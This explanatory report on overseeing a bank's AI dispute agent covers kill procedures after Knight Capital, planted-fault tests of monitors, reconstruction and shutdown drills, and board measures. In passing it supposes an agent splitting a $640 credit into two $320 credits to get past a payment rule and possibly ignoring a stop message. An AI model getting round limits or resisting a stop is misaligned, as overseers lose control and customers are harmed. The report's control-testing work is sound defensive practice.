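Senior staff saw large positions building up at the opening in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limits, so whoever watched it had to know them. It also raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight knew how to build automatic shutdowns, because it had them for certain strategies of one trading group.

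Staff then tried to find the fault while the router was still sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly, and those servers began activating the old function too. The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of the episode, although Knight took the loss only afterwards, on the unwanted positions. The SEC concluded that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, which Knight had not given them.

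Bank staff should pause a faulty agent first and look for the cause afterwards. They could easily make the mistake of restoring an older release because it looks safe, but that is another change to a live system. If release 6 of the dispute agent came with a payment rule that checked each credit separately, restoring it would again let the agent split $640 into two credits of $320.

Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after live trading began. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. The SEC wrote its order with hindsight, and the connection between the two events would have been less obvious in 2011. Still, a bank whose dispute agent posts an unapproved credit should check every other agent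 that can post credits.

### Trading rules as a precedent

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality". A firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, at any or all of the trading venues it uses.

The firm's monitoring must also raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. The firm needs a process for acting on alerts as soon as possible, including an orderly withdrawal from the market where necessary. It must periodically test how staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. Knight lost an average of about $850,000 every five seconds, so an alert that quick would have saved a lot of money if someone had been ready to act on it.

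The European Commission also wants different controls for different risks, with checks before an order goes out, alerts during trading and further monitoring afterwards. The same division works for the dispute agent. A payment rule applies before the credit is issued, a check on the hourly total runs while the agent is working, and staff later compare the ledger with the audit trail.

An alert within five seconds is feasible for some of the agent's failures. The agent makes about one tool call every five seconds, so the bank could learn of an unapproved credit before the agent had done much else. Drift cannot be detected that quickly, because one case without evidence is normal and only hundreds of cases can show that the rate of such cases has changed. For a wrong refund, there may be no event to time the alert from, since the bank may never learn that the customer lied.

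The kill function also does less than a bank needs for an agent, because it only cancels orders that have not yet led to trades. At Knight, it could have prevented further trades but would have left the firm holding the shares it had already bought. Most of the dispute agent's mistakes are completed credits and letters, which cancelling pending work would not correct. An investment firm may also be free to stop trading for a day, but the bank's customers still need answers to their disputes. For US credit cards, the legal deadline for resolving a dispute keeps running while the agent is off.

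The dispute agent would also lose money far more slowly than Knight's system did. At its limit of $15,000 an hour, it would need about three and a half years to lose what Knight lost in a morning. The bank can therefore take a few minutes to stop the agent properly, but it has to put much more work into unfinished cases and past errors.

### Stopping the dispute agent

National Law Review advises banks to check whether they can suspend agents, revoke their access, preserve prompts and logs, reverse unauthorised actions and keep critical operations running by other means. The invented bank should first block the agent's user account at the ledger and the mail system, because the model might not obey a message telling it to stop. Blocking the account also stops any automatic retries by the tool software. If the dispute agent shared its account with the agent that refunds fees, the block would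 stop both.

Staff should then save the agent's working memory before they end its sessions. Investigators may need to know what information the agent had, and switching off the servers first could destroy that record.

Blocking the account does not recall requests that the agent has already sent. The invented ledger posts credits within about a second, so almost none are waiting at any moment. If it instead posted them once an hour, up to 60 credits worth $9,000 in total could be queued when staff blocked the account, and the ledger would still post them. The stop procedure would also have to hold that queue so that staff could release the sound credits one by one.

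When a bank pauses an agent, it should cancel all unused approvals, which are easy to forget, and request new ones. Suppose a person approved a refund a minute before the pause, based on a summary that the faulty agent had written. If the approval stays valid, the agent can post the credit as soon as somebody restarts it.

There will be few half-finished cases if the bank pauses the agent during the day. At 83 cases an hour and about two minutes of work per case, the agent is working on about three at any moment, and perhaps two more are waiting for approval. What staff do with each one depends on the state it was in:

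| State at the pause | What staff do |
| --- | --- |
| Open, Read or Ready | Decide the claim again from the original documents |
| Waiting | Cancel the request for approval, then decide the claim |
| Cleared | Look for the credit's reference in the ledger before doing anything else |
| Decided | Check the decision, correct it if necessary and write the letter |
| With a person | Carry on, but check anything the agent summarised |

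The Cleared cases are the most likely to go wrong. The agent may have sent the request just before the pause and received no reply, so the customer may already have the money. An employee who posts the credit by hand without checking could pay twice.

The bank may also have to stop agents that it doesn't run. Morrison Foerster report that the OCC's resilience component extends to external agents that interact with the bank through the bank's own channels. For example, a customer's faulty AI assistant could file the same dispute hundreds of times. Shutting down the bank's own agent would leave those claims piling up, so the bank needs a separate limit on how many claims it accepts from one source, and a way for customers to reach a person.

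### Handing the work back to staff

According to Greenberg Traurig, banks may wish to plan for agents that operate incorrectly as well as for outages. In an outage, staff can often wait for the system to return and trust its earlier work. If an agent has made faulty decisions, they may have to check old cases while also handling new ones.

If a person needs 15 minutes to decide a dispute from scratch, 2,000 cases a day take 500 hours, or about 63 people. Suppose the invented bank has kept 20 trained staff. They can decide 640 cases a day, so the queue grows by 1,360 a day while the agent is paused and reaches 4,080 after three days. When the agent restarts, it handles the new cases, and the 20 staff need more than six working days to clear the old ones. During the pause, staff should first take the claims closest to a legal deadline and those from customers who urgently need the money.

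If the agent recommended decisions and staff posted the credits, the same 20 people could handle 1,920 cases a day at five minutes each, nearly enough to keep up. But this is safe only if the fault lies in how the agent acts, such as posting credits twice. If the agent misreads evidence, its recommendations will be wrong too, and staff will have little time to notice in five minutes.

The bank can also fall back to the agent's previous release if the current one introduced the fault and the old one passes its tests again. This won't help if the cause is a document that both releases read or a change by the model's provider.

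A bank that relies on staff as its fallback also has to keep them in practice. If the agent has decided almost every dispute for two years, some of the 20 staff may never have handled one alone. Giving them a small random share of ordinary claims would maintain their skills and give the bank human decisions to compare with the agent's.

### Repairing the errors

A fault can begin before the alarm goes off. In the earlier CUSUM example, the agent decided 610 cases at the higher rate before the alarm. If staff can find the date of the cause, such as an edit to the refund policy, they should search from that date. Otherwise, they should search from the last date on which tests showed normal behaviour.

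Suppose the bank's engineers began to cut merchants' files to ten pages, and somebody noticed after 12 days. The agent decided 24,000 cases in that time. The bank compares the stored copies of what the agent received with the merchants' originals and finds that 1,200 files had been cut. Staff have to reopen all 1,200 cases, which takes 300 hours at 15 minutes each. Reviewing only a sample would show roughly how many decisions were wrong, but it would not identify everyone the bank should repay. Waiting for complaints would identify even fewer of them.

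In some cases, the missing pages contained proof of delivery, and the merchant or the bank paid for a false claim. In others, they contained the merchant's admission that it had sent the wrong goods, and the agent rejected an honest customer's claim. The bank should pay those customers what it owes them, including any interest or fees caused by the refusal.

Taking back a mistaken credit needs more care. The customer has a letter granting the refund and may have spent the money, so an automatic reversal could overdraw the account and cause further charges. If the customer is honest and the amount is small, the bank may do better to absorb the loss. If it does reverse a credit, it should leave the original ledger entry in place and post a second entry that cites the original's reference. The audit trail then shows both the mistake and the correction, and the shared reference helps staff avoid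 reversing the same credit twice.

The agent that made the mistakes should not decide who was affected, because it may misread the same documents again. People who did not do the repair should also make the final check, a step that Legal 500 lists among the OCC's suggestions. At the invented bank, internal audit could draw 300 cases at random from the 22,800 the search had ruled out. Even if all 300 had been ruled out correctly, the search could have missed almost 1% of the 22,800, or more than 200 people. The auditors should therefore draw a bigger sample if the fault had cost customers large sums.

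## Testing whether the monitoring and the records work

The invented bank now has payment rules, a drift alarm, an audit trail and a procedure for stopping its dispute agent. Even if the documents on all four are faultless, an internal auditor can't tell from them whether the alarm goes off or whether the employee on call at night can log in. The OCC (2026), in its framework for examiners, describes assurance as evidence that an agent's controls "continue to operate effectively". To get that evidence, someone has to make things go wrong on purpose and see what the bank notices.

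The testers should come from outside card operations, for example the model risk team or internal audit. Greenberg Traurig report that, under the OCC's framework, uses may warrant more frequent audits if they are consequential, fast-changing or highly autonomous, and the dispute agent is arguably all three.

### Planting faults

A planted fault is a run that testers have deliberately made wrong. The safest place to plant one is a test copy of the bank's systems with a dummy ledger. The testers take records of correct runs, change one thing in each, and feed them to the monitor among a few thousand unaltered runs. The unaltered runs are needed to measure false alarms, since a monitor that flagged everything would catch every planted fault.

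A test copy can differ from the live system, for instance if somebody switched off a live rule to clear a backlog. The testers should therefore repeat a few faults in the live system, using invented customers whose accounts and postal addresses belong to the bank, so that no money or letter can reach a stranger. Only the testers should know which runs they planted. They can give an outside party a cryptographic hash of the list beforehand, so that nobody can remove the missed faults afterwards without being detected.

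AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a Financial Stability Board consultation, sketches such a test for an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. An independent tester tries forbidden actions, and the report records the pass mark, the findings, the fixes and the retest. The example is hypothetical. It also cites AIUC's own standard for AI agents, so the company has an interest in this kind of assessment.

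Suppose the invented bank plants 200 faults and catches 184, or 92%. The usual way to calculate a 95% interval for such a share is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.92, *n* = 200 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 87% to 95%. This range is valid only if the 200 faults differ from one another. If the testers copied one fault 200 times and changed only the customer's name, they would learn almost nothing about other faults.

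The overall figure also hides large differences:

| Planted fault | Planted | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Credit posted before its approval | 40 | 40 |
| Credit larger than the disputed payment | 40 | 40 |
| Another customer's record opened | 40 | 39 |
| Letter announces a credit that the agent has not posted | 40 | 37 |
| Agent decides a claim in which the customer threatens to sue | 40 | 28 |

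The bank caught only 70% of the 40 threats to sue, and with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 55% to 82%. The bank can use this row, but not the 92% figure, to identify what to repair.

A fault should count as caught only if software blocked it or a person acted on the alert in time. If staff had dismissed 20 of the 184 correct alerts as false, the bank would have caught 164 faults, or 82%.

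Testers can check approvers in the same way. Deloitte's *AI Operating Models in Banking* suggests that banks measure whether human intervention has become "nominal, rather than real", but offers no test for this. The invented bank could send its approvers 40 refund requests in which the merchant's document contradicts the agent's summary, and count how many they reject. It should tell the approvers that it sometimes runs such tests. The warning may make them more careful than usual, which would slightly distort the measurement but probably benefit the bank.

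Testing the drift alarm requires a sustained change in the records rather than single bad runs. Testers can copy past records and, from a moment they keep secret, raise the share of cases decided without the merchant's evidence from 0.5% to 1.5%. They repeat this 200 times with different starting points. The alarm should take about 690 cases, or eight hours, on average to go off, and chance would rarely move the average of 200 trials by more than about 100 cases. An average of 1,400 would mean that the live alarm differs in some way from the calculation behind it.

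### Why planted faults flatter the monitor

Testers can plant only the faults they think of, and these tend to be the ones that somebody has already written a rule for. In Mohammadi's refund-desk test, for example, the eight fixed rules caught every fault of four types but none of the other two types. A tester who had planted only those four types would have reported a catch rate of 100% instead of 67%.

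Planted faults are also simpler than real ones. The tester changes one detail in an otherwise ordinary run, while a real fault may come with a missing file, a slow system and a customer whose story is hard to follow. Staff who suspect a test is running read alerts more carefully.

The share of faults a monitor catches also depends on how common each type is. The invented test had equal numbers of each type. If half of the faults in live use were overlooked threats to sue and the other four types made up the rest equally, the same monitor would catch about 84% of all faults.

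Testers can plant faults like those the bank has seen before. Deloitte describes a hypothetical bank that replaces a manual process with an agent. The old process included a compliance review that regularly caught errors in data from an outside supplier, and nobody rebuilt that check. A tester could have found the gap before customers did by asking the former reviewers what errors they used to catch and planting those. Complaints and past incidents are also good sources of faults.

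The better remedy is to read runs that the monitor passed. At the higher of the two thresholds considered earlier, the dispute agent's monitor raises about 42 alerts a day, of which 9.6 on average are real, and passes about 1,960 runs. Suppose staff read a random sample of 1,500 passed runs and find five faulty ones. That implies about 6.5 missed runs a day, so the monitor catches around 60% of real faults, with a range of about 39% to 77%. Even the top of that range is well below the 92% from planted faults. Reading the sample takes 125 hours at five minutes a run. The bank needs a sample this large because faulty runs are rare.

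### The reconstruction drill

In a reconstruction drill, someone from outside the team has to work out what the agent did in a past case using only the records. The testers should draw the cases at random from the ledger and the letter service rather than the audit trail, because a sample from the audit trail can't include a credit that the audit software never recorded.

The invented bank might sample 20 small refunds, 20 refunds that needed approval and 20 refusals from the past two years. An auditor who has never worked in card operations gets the records and an hour per case to establish what the agent read and in what order, which release and limits were in force, who approved the action and what the agent then did. A second person checks the answers against the ledger and the letters.

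Deloitte proposes a similar test of whether a bank can reconstruct a "recent" autonomous decision within a set time. Recent decisions are easy to reconstruct because the agent is still running and its developers still work at the bank. IBM's auditor might ask after 12 months, so the sample has to include old decisions and some from earlier releases.

The auditor should also start without the agent's written reasoning. AIUC argues that banks should rely on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and approvals, and treat the model's own explanation as unverified. If the auditor can explain a refund only after reading the agent's reasons, the other records are incomplete.

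Suppose the auditor reconstructs 57 of the 60 cases, or 95%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 98%. The three failures matter more than the percentage. In one, the bank had stored a link to the merchant's file, which the merchant has since replaced. In another, the approval came from a shared account, so nobody can tell who gave it. In the third, the ledger contains a credit that is missing from the audit trail.

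The third failure could be a single lost record, or credits may be reaching the ledger by a route that the audit trail doesn't cover. The drill is a poor way to find out which. If 30 of the day's 1,430 credits were missing from the audit trail, a random sample of 60 credits would miss all 30 of them 28% of the time. Software can check every credit in the ledger against the audit trail each day, so the bank should use the drill to test whether a stranger can understand the records, which software can't judge.

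Steptoe adds that banks should consider whether they can identify the customers affected by an error. The drill can test this by starting from a past change instead of a case. For example, the tester names the two weeks when an old refund policy was in force and asks for every customer whose claim the agent decided under it. Card operations might need a morning to do this, or might be unable to do it if its records do not include the policy version.

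### The shutdown drill

A shutdown drill measures the time from the alarm to the agent's last action. The testers might start one on a Sunday night by planting an attempt to post an unapproved credit to a test account. They have told the head of card operations, but not the person on call:

| Time | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 02:10 | The alarm reaches the employee on call |
| 02:14 | The employee opens it |
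| 02:21 | The employee decides to pause the agent |
| 02:23 | The ledger and the mail system start to reject the agent's requests |
| 03:00 | The mail system sends the letters it accepted before 02:23 |

Card operations would probably report 13 minutes, in which the agent posts about 13 credits worth $1,950. But the agent's last action reaches customers after 50 minutes, because the mail system sends letters once an hour. About 32 letters leave at three o'clock, so if the fault had been wrong refusals, about 32 customers would have received one after the bank had stopped the agent. A written procedure might easily leave out the letters, since the people who wrote it were probably thinking about money.

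The bank should therefore stop timing at the last entry in the ledger and the letter service, not when somebody presses the button. It should also hold some drills without warning, because an announced drill tests whether the procedure works but not whether anyone answers the phone.

The National Law Review recommends including AI scenarios in business continuity tests and in tabletop exercises, where staff talk through an incident. Tabletop exercises help settle who can make which decisions, and they take few resources. But an employee who says "I would revoke the agent's access" may not discover until a real incident that their account lacks permission to do so.

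The drill should continue long enough to test the staff who take over. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a note by the law firm Burges Salmon on a global survey, lists "collective forgetting", where people forget how to intervene by hand, among the key risks. The invented bank's plan assumes that 20 people can each decide a dispute in 15 minutes, or 640 a day between them. If the drill shows that they need 25 minutes, they can decide only 384 a day, and the queue will grow much faster than planned.

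A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. After four successes in four attempts, the bank can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above about 47%. Drills are mainly useful for finding specific obstacles, such as the hourly post.

### Measures for a board or an examiner

A board does not need 40 charts. Six numbers would tell it most of what these tests found:

| Measure | Invented result | How it can mislead |
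| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of actions recorded | 42,870 of 42,900 credits in 30 days | Covers credits, not records the agent read |
| Share of planted faults caught | 184 of 200 | Real faults are harder to catch |
| Time to detect | Seconds for an unapproved credit, about eight hours for drift in the use of evidence | Leaves out faults that nobody detected |
| False alarms | About 32 a day, out of 42 alerts | Falls if staff make the monitor less sensitive |
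| Time to contain | 50 minutes from alarm to last action | Comes from one drill |
| Share of cases reconstructed | 57 of 60 within an hour | Depends on how old the cases are |

The bank has to report these numbers together because it can improve most of them by making another worse. For example, raising the monitor's threshold reduces false alarms but lets more faults through. Time to detect also looks excellent if the monitor catches only the obvious faults.

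AIUC and Deloitte propose some of the same measures. AIUC suggests that banks track how long they take to detect, contain, reverse or reconcile mistaken actions, and Deloitte uses the term "governance latency" for the time to identify, contain and remedy an error. Neither gives results from a bank, so a board cannot yet tell whether 50 minutes is good by industry standards. It can still compare this year's result with last year's and consider how much harm the agent could do in that time.

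### What firms have in place

Official evidence is clearest for Britain. In the 2026 survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, 84% of respondents had central governance or model-risk forums, according to Lewis Silkin. Controls were stronger before deployment than after it. Firms widely reported human approval, pre-launch reviews and supplier checks, but ongoing monitoring and periodic review were much less common. The result that comes closest to a drill is not encouraging. Many firms rated their cloud suppliers as highly critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving them.

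The FCA found similar gaps when it tested firms' systems during 2026. Some firms added governance only after deployment, and some did not adapt their monitoring as systems changed, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026). These examples don't show how many firms have the problem. Legal 500 reports that the FCA has confirmed its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses, which may produce better data. The trade body techUK lists behavioural drift and human oversight at scale among the challenges firms are still working through.

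Vendors' figures deserve less weight, including those from SAS and Microsoft on drift monitoring and kill switches. A manager at UiPath, which sells software for overseeing agents, writes in TechRadar's *Financial Services’ next AI risk is the workflow nobody can explain* that 48% of British financial executives say their firms use agentic AI, and that more than a quarter report no or limited controls for complying with the law. The manager does not name the survey behind these figures.

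All these figures show whether firms have a control, but none measures how well it works, such as the share of problems caught, how long a shutdown takes or the share of cases reconstructed. A bank would count as having a kill switch even if nobody had ever used it.

### Cost and small banks

A full round of tests would take the invented bank's staff an estimated 300 hours. Preparing 200 planted faults at half an hour each takes 100 hours, and reading 1,500 passed runs takes 125. Reconstructing 60 cases at an average of 45 minutes each takes 45 hours, and a three-hour shutdown drill with ten people takes 30. Two rounds a year would therefore take 600 hours, compared with the 500 hours staff would need to decide by hand the disputes the agent handles in one day.

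The calculation is very different for a small bank with 20 disputes a day, where the same 300 hours equal 60 days of the agent's work. The bank could plant 30 faults instead of 200. If it caught 28, the interval would run from 79% to 98%. That is too wide for a precise claim, but 30 faults are enough to reveal a rule that does not work at all. The bank should not cut back on the shutdown drill, which takes one evening and is no harder to justify when the agent handles fewer cases.

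Small banks that use the same supplier could also share an audit of it. AIUC notes that the Financial Stability Board's draft practices already discuss pooled audits. A pooled audit could cover the supplier's software, but each bank would still have to test its own limits, staff and ledger.

The cheapest option for a small bank may be to give the agent less authority. If employees check and post every credit themselves, 20 cases a day at five minutes each take less than two hours. The bank then doesn't need an alarm that can stop a payment within seconds, though the employees could still become careless.

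In October 2025 the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) said it would not criticise a community bank, which it defines as one with less than $30 billion in assets, solely for how often or how extensively it validates its models, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks* (2025). It is unclear how far this extends to agents, which the April 2026 guidance on models excludes. The OCC also wants examiners of community banks to consider how large, complex and risky the bank is and how much its AI does on its own, according to Sheppard's *OCC Issues Examiner Framework For Banks' Use Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

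The agent's autonomy should probably count for more than the bank's size. A customer who wrongly loses a $640 dispute is no better off at a small bank than at a large one. A small bank whose agent pays refunds unsupervised needs a working stop procedure more than a large bank whose agent only drafts letters.

### When monitoring becomes paperwork

Some bankers and officials object that this kind of supervision produces documents rather than safety. They have a point, because a team could produce several of the materials that Steptoe suggests a bank might show an examiner without testing the agent. Steptoe's list includes risk assessments, defined limits, test results, escalation procedures and incident records. Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies* says that bank examinations have been more of a "check-the-box" exercise in the past, and that US agencies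 now want to put real financial risks ahead of process and documentation.

That change of emphasis would favour a bank that can stop its agent over one that only has a long policy about stopping it. But it could also lead examiners to ignore the dispute agent. If that agent wrongly refused 20 claims a day, each for $150, customers would lose $3,000 a day without any risk appearing in the bank's finances.

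If the testers plant the same 200 faults in their drills every year, the team will tune the monitor to those faults and the score will approach 100% without any gain for customers. The testers should replace a good part of the set each time and keep some old faults to check that earlier repairs still hold.

The bank should also decide in advance what it will do if the results are poor. For example, the invented bank could decide that if the monitor catches fewer than 80% of any type of planted fault, the agent loses the permission that makes the fault possible until it passes a retest. A result of 28 caught out of 40 is 70%, so the agent would have to pass every claim that mentions a lawyer or a court to staff for a decision. AIUC asks the Financial Stability Board to publish at least one case in which a firm restricted, delayed or rejected an AI system because the evidence or the controls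 were insufficient. A bank could look for such a case in its own files. If several years of tests have never led it to restrict an agent or change a rule, the tests are probably too easy or nobody is acting on the results.
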